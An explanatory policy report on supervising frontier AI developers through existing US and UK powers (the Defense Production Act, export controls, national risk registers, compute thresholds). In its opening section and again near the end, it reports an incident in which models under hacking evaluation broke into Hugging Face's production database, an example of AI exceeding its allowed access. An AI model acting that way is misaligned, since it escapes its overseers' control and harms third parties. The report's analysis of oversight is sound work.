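# Overseeing Frontier AI with Existing Regulatory and Risk-Assessment Powers

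## What does it mean to oversee frontier AI with existing powers?

Overseeing frontier AI with existing powers means using laws passed for other purposes to supervise the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In the United States, these laws include the Defense Production Act of 1950, export controls on technology with military uses, and consumer protection law. The European Union has a law that covers such systems, the AI Act, but the US Congress and the UK Parliament have passed nothing comparable, so American and British officials who want to restrain a developer have to rely on existing powers.

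Developers train foundation models with very large amounts of data and computing power, and these models can then support many applications, from chatbots to coding tools. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier" only for the most capable foundation models. Its examples from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken.

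A law needs a more precise threshold for frontier AI than "most capable". New York's RAISE Act, a state law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the count includes later fine-tuning by the developer. A fixed number is easy to check but becomes outdated. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want lawmakers to keep a way of revising or replacing them. The older powers have no threshold based on either capability or training computation, so an official who wants to use them has to fit the model into an existing category, such as an "item" under the export rules or a business "practice" under consumer law.

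Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or damage on a national or global scale, and AI could cause it in two main ways. The first is misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), gives the example of a terrorist group that acquires a biological weapon with a model's help. The second is loss of control, in which the system takes harmful actions that the people in charge of it did not intend or cannot stop. A small instance occurred in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained access to its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the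 breach began inside an internal evaluation, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A power that applies only when a model is sold or published would have come too late. Experts disagree about how likely either misuse or loss of control is to end in catastrophe.

### Statutes, regulations, orders and promises

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A US federal statute needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, which makes it slow to pass and hard to undo. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted federal AI law in August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent.

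A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a power in a statute, and it too has the force of law. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for example, forbid certain exports without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. A US agency must normally publish a proposed rule and invite public comments before the rule takes effect ("notice and comment").

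An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal agencies. It can bind a private company only by drawing on another legal authority, nearly always a statute. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 to direct the Commerce Department to make AI developers report on their training runs, security and safety tests. President Trump has since rescinded the order, which did not require a vote of Congress. Representative Ted Lieu holds that an executive order also cannot override state law by itself. His office responded to a Trump order on AI by saying that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws", Broadband Breakfast reports.

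A company that breaks a voluntary commitment usually faces no penalty. The White House Accord, which the heads of six technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. So is the access that developers give to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that such cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents. The American record gives this warning some support. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways round them in the past two years.

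Regulations and executive orders both get their authority from statutes, and this is the main constraint on using an old power for a new purpose. Under the US Constitution, Congress makes the law, and an agency may do only what Congress has empowered it to do. For example, section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives the President authority to obtain information from industry for national defence. A presidential order passed that authority to the Commerce Department, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends out the surveys. If BIS demanded something that section 705 does not cover, the President's backing would not make the demand lawful.

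A court can set aside an act that exceeds an agency's authority, which lawyers call *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"). LawAI illustrates where that authority might end with a 2002 bioterrorism statute, which tells the Department of Health and Human Services to set security measures that keep criminals and terrorists away from listed pathogens and toxins. A frontier model might help someone make a pathogen, so on a very broad reading of the statute, the department could regulate models too. LawAI expects that courts would probably reject a licensing scheme based on that reading alone.

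### Five tasks of oversight

Whatever the legal instrument, a government that wants to limit catastrophic risk from AI has five things to do.

1. It has to learn what developers do: which models they are training, what those models can do, and how the company uses them internally. This takes either a power to demand information and access or insiders who can speak without losing their jobs.
2. It has to assess the risk. Somebody outside the company must be able to test the model and check the company's claims, and somebody with public authority must decide how much risk is acceptable.
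3. It has to set requirements that bind before any harm occurs, for example on safety evidence before release, on the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters), or on containment during internal tests.
4. It has to be able to stop a dangerous activity, whether that is a training run, a release or a use inside the company. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, the order must come before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.
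5. It has to respond to an incident: hear of it quickly, contain it, find the cause and settle who pays.

The ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in British arrangements fit fairly easily under these headings. For example, statutory access to models and protection for whistleblowers belong to the first task, while incident reporting and liability belong to the fifth. ARI's six minimum conditions for a US federal law cover similar ground, but none deals specifically with incidents.

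Separating the tasks is useful because a power that serves one may not help with the next. Section 705 of the DPA, for example, lets the Commerce Department ask questions but not forbid anything. Even the fifth task can stall when basic facts are missing. After a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry in November 2026, the Prime Minister said that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but investigators had yet to establish the cause.

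### The 2024 survey of existing authorities

LawAI framed the question more narrowly, defining "AI Oversight" as a comprehensive regime under which the US government would track and license both the hardware for making frontier systems and the creation of those systems, and would license their dissemination, or "proliferation". Tracking means knowing who holds the chips or is training a model, and licensing means that nobody may go ahead without permission. The memorandum surveys federal law for anything that might contribute to such a regime, deliberately erring on the side of inclusion, and sorts the results into eleven groups, starting with the most relevant.

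| Authority | Original concern | Parts of oversight it might serve | Likelihood of use, as LawAI saw it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Industry's contribution to national defence | Hardware, creation, proliferation | Already in use to track creation; further use reasonably likely |
| Export controls (chiefly the EAR) | Technology with military uses going abroad | Hardware, creation, proliferation | Already in use for chips; new uses likely soon |
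| Emergency powers: International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and section 606(c) of the Communications Act | Foreign transactions; radio stations and devices | Hardware, creation, proliferation | IEEPA already in use, for checks on foreign cloud customers; section 606(c) unlikely |
| Conditions on federal funding | Terms of government contracts and grants | Hardware, creation, proliferation | Reasonably likely |
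| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) consumer protection | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Creation, proliferation | Somewhat likely for tracking, unlikely for licensing |
| Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | Foreign stakes in US companies | Hardware, creation | Unlikely directly, though it could help |
| Atomic Energy Act | Secret data on nuclear weapons | Creation, proliferation | Somewhat unlikely |
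| Copyright law | Copying of protected works | Creation, proliferation | Unlikely directly |
| Antitrust law | Anticompetitive conduct | Hardware, creation | Unlikely directly; non-enforcement could allow safety pacts between developers |
| Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Making such weapons, or helping others to | Creation, proliferation | Unlikely |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Dangerous pathogens and toxins | Creation, proliferation | Unlikely |

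The last column estimates whether a government would try to use a power. LawAI chose not to estimate whether the attempt would survive in court, because that would depend too heavily on how the agency went about it. A high ranking therefore doesn't mean that using the power would be legal.

Even near the top of the ranking, the bolder uses looked improbable. The DPA purports to let the President allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, the President could use this power to create a partial licensing scheme by allocating scarce chips only to companies that meet safety conditions. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the related power to prioritise government orders to increase production of masks and ventilators, which is close to the opposite of restraining an industry. Lower in the ranking,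 the obstacles are more basic. Funding conditions might not reach a company that takes no federal money, and there is no precedent for using the weapons statutes to sue a developer over a tool that a third party might misuse.

LawAI concludes that existing law cannot supply the full regime, mainly because the executive does not normally create a licensing programme for a transformative technology without Congress, and in the vast majority of cases should not. The details of any one statute matter less to this conclusion.

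That seems right, but the standard is demanding. A government could fall well short of comprehensive licensing and still manage some of the five tasks. The definition also doesn't specify who would test a model or what should happen after an incident. Events have since shifted some of the estimates. Executive Order 14110, whose instruction to collect reports helped put the DPA first, is no longer in force. Export controls have extended beyond chips, since the Trump administration used them in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Mythos-class models. ARI regards that step, together with a request that OpenAI temporarily hold back GPT-5.6, as a de facto licensing scheme.

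### Why governments reach for old powers

Speed is a large part of overseeing frontier AI with existing powers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once, with no notice and comment. It sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia on 26 August 2022 to restrict certain sales to China and Russia. When Nvidia later redesigned its chips to fit the published limits, BIS issued a new rule in October 2023 and waived the usual 30-day wait, so the rule took effect within days. A new statute can be slow to take effect even after it passes. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out that most measures in the bill they consider strongest would take effect only after 18 months.

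Legislatures have also not acted. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the bills had reached the floor of the House. British ministers have held back from legislating too. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to "use every power at our disposal" and to legislate where necessary, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that his announcement contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers.

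Existing powers may also suit a government that dislikes new rules. In Goodwin's *Why State AI Laws Are Piling Up* (2026), a partner at the law firm describes the Trump administration's posture on AI as deregulatory, yet that administration restricted Anthropic's models. Using existing powers leaves the executive to decide when to act and against whom. Critics object to this discretion, and ARI wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting a model and penalties that do not depend on political whims.

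As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute. Three proposals, the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) finds no consensus on the core ideas, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but the President has objected to anything that might slow the industry. The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI either. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services, is still before Parliament. The government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents on 19 October, and Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* expects the detail to follow in secondary legislation.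 Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. On 30 November the Prime Minister promised to pass the bill and to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but 10 Downing Street's account of his plans includes no bill on frontier models. Some American states have already passed frontier AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* sets out. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports, and Illinois also requires independent audits, which begin in 2028 (Tam, *United States*). ARI objected in the summer of 2026 that no existing law requires a developer's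 safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

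## Can national risk assessments handle catastrophic risk from AI?

Many governments keep a ranked list of the disasters that could strike their country and use it to decide what to prepare for. This list, called a national risk assessment, serves the second task of oversight, assessing risk, and a government can add AI to it without passing a law. But the usual method depends on an estimate of how likely each disaster is, and no country has a history of AI catastrophes to base that estimate on.

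### How the United Kingdom scores a risk

The British list is the National Risk Register, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government published the current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Each risk belongs to a department, which begins by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario". This is the worst plausible version of the event once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The current pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms.

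The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because hostile threats change faster. Analysts can usually draw on data from past accidents and weather. For attacks, as the Cabinet Office explained in *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), they assess the attackers' intent, the attackers' capability and the vulnerability of the targets, and combine the three judgements into one percentage.

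The department then scores the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. It combines these into a single score, and in the 2026 edition the most severe consequences have the most influence on the result. This is an improvement on the method in an older edition, the UK government's *National risk register of civil emergencies chapter 3 methodology*, which took the mean of five scores. Under that method, an event that scored 5 for deaths and 1 on everything else would have scored 1.8 overall.

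The likelihood bands below are from 2026. The impact figures come from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025). The two scales are independent, so a risk can have a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
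| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials plot the two scores on a matrix. A new pandemic, for example, scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Each likelihood band represents probabilities about five times as high as the band below it. In the summaries of individual risks, lines extending from the plotted point show how uncertain the estimate is.

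Outside experts challenge the scores before they become final. A government document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) names ten review groups, on subjects such as cyber security, human welfare and behavioural science. None of the ten deals specifically with AI, though the list is not exhaustive and predates the current register.

The last step is to assign responsibility for each risk. A lead department plans for each one, and the UK government reported in June 2025 that it had updated the governance of every catastrophic risk. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires local bodies such as councils and emergency services to assess the risk of emergencies from time to time, according to the London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register*. Neither arrangement places any duty on AI developers.

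### Where AI fits in the British assessments

The register covers acute risks, meaning discrete events that call for an emergency response. The government classes AI, like climate change and antibiotic resistance, as a chronic risk, one that does gradual damage over many years. AI therefore has no likelihood or impact score of its own. In February 2026, a Cabinet Office minister was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), pointed to AI's existing classification as a chronic risk. The guide published five months later keeps AI in that category.

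The UK government assesses chronic risks separately, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, which covers 26 of them. Officials judged that probabilities work less well for these risks, so they relied instead on a literature review, workshops about possible futures, and a map of how the risks affect one another. The AI chapter concentrates on frontier models, which it links to the design of biological weapons, more sophisticated cyberattacks and organised crime. It warns that progress could outpace safety measures, but it has no scenario for loss of control. Other parts of government seem to take fast progress seriously. The technology department's answer to a related question, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), included very rapid progress with "transformative impacts on society and national security" among the possibilities under study.

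AI can still affect the scored register indirectly, because departments must provide evidence at every update of how chronic risks worsen acute ones. If a model made it easier to build a biological weapon, the department responsible could raise the likelihood of a biological attack. This works reasonably well for misuse, which causes kinds of emergency that planners already know. The 2026 edition added cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives all three the same score, a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact.

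Loss of control is harder to fit into national risk assessments. If a model under test broke into outside systems without anyone's instruction, it would be unclear whether to score this as an attack or an accident. The choice matters because attacks are scored on their likelihood over two years and accidents over five. A hazard with a constant 3% chance of occurring in two years has a 7.3% chance of occurring in five, so it would score 3 as an attack and 4 as an accident. The method for attacks also requires assessing the attacker's intent, which is awkward when there is no human attacker.

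The register also doesn't distinguish between catastrophes of very different sizes. Its highest impact band, "catastrophic", starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so an event that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 20 million would both score 5. The matrix might omit the most extreme AI scenarios altogether, because the reasonable worst case excludes highly unlikely extremes.

### Three American counterparts

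The US Congress asked for an assessment closer to the extreme cases. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, passed as part of the annual defence bill, covers events that could seriously set back human civilisation. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that, with expert estimates of likelihood and consequences over the next 30 years. The Act also requires a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test it.

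RAND, a research organisation, carried out the assessment for the two agencies and published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI. The researchers could use physical records to estimate how often asteroids and comets strike and supervolcanoes erupt. AI has no such record, and the researchers treated it largely as something that could make the other hazards worse. The Act puts duties only on federal agencies, so developers need not supply information for the assessment, and a finding that the risk is too high would have no legal effect on any company. The ten-year cycle is also very slow for a technology whose developers replace their leading models within months.

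Federal agencies also assess risk sector by sector. The United States recognises 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, each with at least one lead agency, such as the Department of Energy for electricity. Congress wrote this role into statute in 2021. Executive Order 14110 then required the agencies to assess the risks of AI in their sectors every year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the first round in December 2024. It found that none of the assessments measured both how much harm AI could do and how probable that harm was, the two measures the British matrix requires. The Department of Homeland Security drew on the assessments to write voluntary safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. The yearly duty to assess AI lapsed with the order. The assessments themselves do not bind companies, though some lead agencies can impose binding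 rules on operators under other laws.

The AI Risk Management Framework is a guide for organisations that build or use AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published it in January 2023 after Congress asked for a voluntary framework. Under its four functions, an organisation should assign responsibility for risk ("govern"), describe the system and the people it could affect ("map"), test and track the risks ("measure"), and decide what to do about them ("manage"). A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including easier access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

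The framework is voluntary unless a contract or another law requires it. Texas lets a company rely on compliance with NIST's supplement as part of a defence under the state's AI statute. NIST also leaves each organisation to choose how much risk it will tolerate, so a developer could follow every step conscientiously and still accept a risk that the public would reject.

### A worked example with illustrative numbers

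Suppose attackers use a frontier model to find flaws in the control systems of Britain's electricity network, and shut down the whole transmission system in winter. The UK's 2025 risk register contains nearly the same scenario, without the AI model. In it, everyone without a backup generator loses power immediately, water and telecommunications are then affected, and full restoration takes up to seven days. The published score is not much help, because the government publishes only an average for all cyberattacks on infrastructure, an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4, so an attack that temporarily cut off one region's fuel supply has the same score as a national blackout.

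The example therefore needs its own inputs, and all of them are illustrative. Let the blackout cause 1,500 deaths and cost £20 billion, which gives an impact of 5. For the likelihood over two years, assume a 25% chance that a serious group decides to attack, a 40% chance that the group is skilled enough with the model's help, and a 30% chance that the defences fail. The government does not publish a formula for combining these judgements, so the example simply multiplies them:

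0.25 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.03, or 3%.

The table shows what happens if the true likelihood is ten times lower or higher, using a new pandemic on the 2026 matrix for comparison.

| Likelihood over two years | Likelihood score | Impact score | Position on the matrix | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2 | 5 | Two likelihood bands below a new pandemic | 4.5 |
| 3% | 3 | 5 | One band below | 45 |
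| 30% | 5 | 5 | One band above | 450 |

Moderate misjudgements could produce an error of this size. If each of the three inputs is too low by a factor of slightly more than two, the result is too low by a factor of ten. For example, if the true chances are 54%, 86% and 65%, they multiply to about 30%, but the assessment would give about 3%. Specialists could easily disagree by a factor of two about what a group of hackers might do with next year's models.

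Historical data would not settle the matter, because Great Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has handled many smaller events, including 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem between January and May 2026, Computer Weekly reports. The NCSC also expects that attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a speech at the defence think tank. British intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean a 55–75% chance. But that forecast is about whether attackers will use AI in this way, and it gives little idea of how often such attacks would black out the country.

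The uncertainty matters fairly little for emergency planning, because the register is meant to prepare the country for consequences that many risks share. Hospitals need generators whether a hacker or a storm cuts off the power. But a government that wanted to delay a model's release would need to know how much the model adds to the risk. If the chance of a blackout were 2% without the model and 3% with it, the case for delay would depend on the one extra percentage point, which the register has no place to record.

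### Do such methods fail for unprecedented risks?

A lack of precedent can't by itself explain why AI has no score in the British risk register. The government partly agrees with the objection that scoring an unprecedented event only makes a guess look precise, since it gave doubts about probabilities as a reason for assessing chronic risks differently. But it hasn't applied this view consistently. Britain has never suffered a large-scale chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack either, yet officials gave one an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 in the 2025 register. In the 2026 edition they moved it to a lower likelihood band but still scored it.

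Covid-19 is a useful test of the objection because pandemics were already in the register. Before 2023 the planning scenario assumed an illness like influenza, and officials expected influenza plans to overlap considerably with plans for other respiratory diseases. The government has since begun to use multiple, more varied scenarios. For AI too, a sensible probability may be of limited use if planners attach it to too narrow a scenario.

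Structured expert judgement is a way to improve experts' guesses. In the method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, each expert first gives ranges for quantities whose true values the organisers know. The organisers then give more weight to the experts whose ranges were accurate and informative when combining answers to the questions that matter. This favours people who know the limits of their knowledge, though skill on the test questions may not carry over to events that have never happened.

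Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI can differ widely. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. These estimates predate today's models, but the nearly eightfold difference is wider than a band on the British scale. Averaging the two groups' estimates would produce a score but hide the disagreement. Expert judgement is probably more useful for narrower questions, such as how much a particular model would improve a novice's chance of breaking into a control system.

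Scenario exercises do not use probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives policymakers five possible futures against which to test their plans. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes them as ranging from slow progress with little disruption to rapid progress with strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". The *Chronic Risks Analysis* has instructions for a similar exercise, in which participants combine several risks, write short scenarios, follow the consequences for up to 20 years or more, and then choose their three most important interventions.

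Such an exercise can expose a practical gap, for example that no official knows who could order a developer to shut down a model, but it can't show whether closing that gap deserves more money than flood defences. The British instructions steer groups away from "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", which is reasonable advice for a business planning its workforce but not for assessing catastrophic risk, where extreme outcomes are the subject. The instructions also tell participants not to reject ideas as too improbable, so an organiser could run the exercise with or without extreme scenarios.

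Probabilistic risk assessment comes from engineering, and its best-known use is in nuclear power. Analysts break an accident into a sequence of smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, when commercial reactors had little accident history. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The study was still valuable because it found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers had concentrated on. A similar analysis of AI might show where safeguards would help most, even if nobody trusted the overall estimate.

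Wisakanto, Rogero, Casheekar and Mallah proposed such a method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). The assessor works systematically through the features of an AI system that could cause harm, such as its capabilities and its access to tools, and traces pathways from those features to damage in the world. The assessor then estimates the likelihood and severity of each pathway and records the uncertainty.

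AI is harder to analyse than a reactor in at least one respect, because the steps in a pathway often depend on each other. In the blackout example, a more capable model could encourage more groups to attack, make them more skilled and weaken the defences at the same time. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In the first, models stay weak and the chances of the three steps are 5%, 10% and 10%. In the second, models become strong and the chances are 45%, 70% and 50%. The averages are still 25%, 40% and 30%, but the chance of a blackout is 0.05% in the first future and 15.75% in the second, which averages 7.9% rather than 3%. The likelihood score rises from 3 to 4 purely because the steps are linked.

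Better evidence could narrow some of these estimates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with developers, can help establish how much a model improves an attacker's skill. An assessor would also need to know how often safeguards fail, how the company uses its unreleased models, and what went wrong in earlier tests. Developers hold most of that information, and neither the British register nor the American Act of 2022 gives officials a right to demand it.

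## Can a government force developers to report what they are building?

The US government can probably force AI developers to report what they are building, and in 2024 it told the largest ones to do so. It used the information-gathering power in section 705 of the Defense Production Act. President Trump ended the requirement in January 2025. A later administration could restore it without a new AI law, but only while Congress keeps section 705 in force. The latest extension appears to expire on 11 December 2026.

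### What the Act allows

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. It originally had seven titles, or parts. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, explains that Congress let four lapse after the war, including the powers to requisition property and to cap prices and wages. Of the three that remain, Title I lets the President make companies prioritize certain orders, and Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various powers, including section 705 and section 708, which shields approved voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust suits.

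All these powers must serve "national defense", but Congress has repeatedly widened the term. In 1950 it covered only military and atomic energy operations, according to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection of critical infrastructure after the September 2001 attacks, and homeland security in 2009. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose loss would debilitate national security, the economy or public health. An official could therefore much more easily connect the Act to a model that can break into power grids than to one that screens job applicants unfairly.

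Under section 705, the President may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person. He can require reports, make companies keep records, and inspect their books and premises. The information must help him administer the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. Officials must first define the inquiry's scope and purpose, and check that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

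A company that wilfully refuses to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The people responsible can be imprisoned for up to a year, which is a more serious threat, and a court can order a company to comply with a subpoena. The government must keep most of what it collects confidential, so the public and outside researchers would learn little from the reports.

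The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America published an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). When LawAI reviewed the power in 2024, BIS had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994.

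### Did Congress renew the power?

Congress has renewed section 705, but only for short periods. Most of the DPA expires on a fixed date unless Congress extends it, and section 705 is not among the few permanent provisions that the Congressional Research Service identifies in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025. In November Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, and in December the annual defence bill extended it to 30 September 2026.

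The next extension came in a stopgap spending act, which Trump signed on 2 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the DPA's expiry to 11 December. The government was still using the DPA in October, when Trump announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

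A House bill would renew the Act for longer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it would extend the Act to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000. It would also set up a subcommittee on emerging technologies, including AI, mainly to study how they affect defence and how government and industry could use them. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

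Short renewals make the Act a poor basis for a continuing duty to report. Congress reauthorised the Act retroactively after it lapsed in 1990–91, but the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment. A developer that ignored a new demand during a lapse would therefore probably escape the penalties in section 705.

### Executive Order 14110 and its threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the only large attempt to use section 705 on AI. Section 4.2 of the order covered companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert design a biological weapon.

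The companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from interference. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they secured them, and the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not clearly require such tests, so a company that did very little testing would have had little to report.

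Until Commerce wrote a more precise definition, the duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. A common approximation for a language model's training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 34 trillion tokens would cross the threshold.

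The table compares this hypothetical model with three real ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from applying the formula to the 37 billion parameters the model uses for each token and the 14.8 trillion tokens its Chinese developer reported.

| Model | Training operations | Share of the threshold | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
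| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20% | No |
| Hypothetical model | 9 × 10²⁵ | 90% | No |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460% | Yes |

GPT-4 was probably the most capable model in the world when Biden signed the order, and its training compute was only a fifth of the threshold. The order was aimed at the next generation of models. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 a month after Trump revoked the order, but presumably did much of the training while the order was still in force.

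A threshold based on training computation is easy to apply early, because a company knows roughly how much computation it plans to use before it knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a poor measure of danger. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat GPT-4 on many tests with about a sixth of the computation. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. And someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it for hacking might use a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also cover many companies whose models pose little risk.

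The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. This applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the precision commonly used for training. Running at 40% of its maximum, a cluster of that size would take 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to train a model at the order's 10²⁶-operation threshold. The two thresholds were therefore fairly consistent, and the cluster requirement could have alerted officials to a company that had the means to train a frontier model but had not declared a plan to do so.

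### The rule that BIS never finished

Commerce announced that it would begin to require reports by 29 January 2024, but published no details of what it asked. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to make the arrangement permanent. A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it had crossed either threshold or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

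Quarterly reports would have given officials a reasonable picture of who was training what, but they would have been too slow for an incident like the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which called for a response within hours or days.

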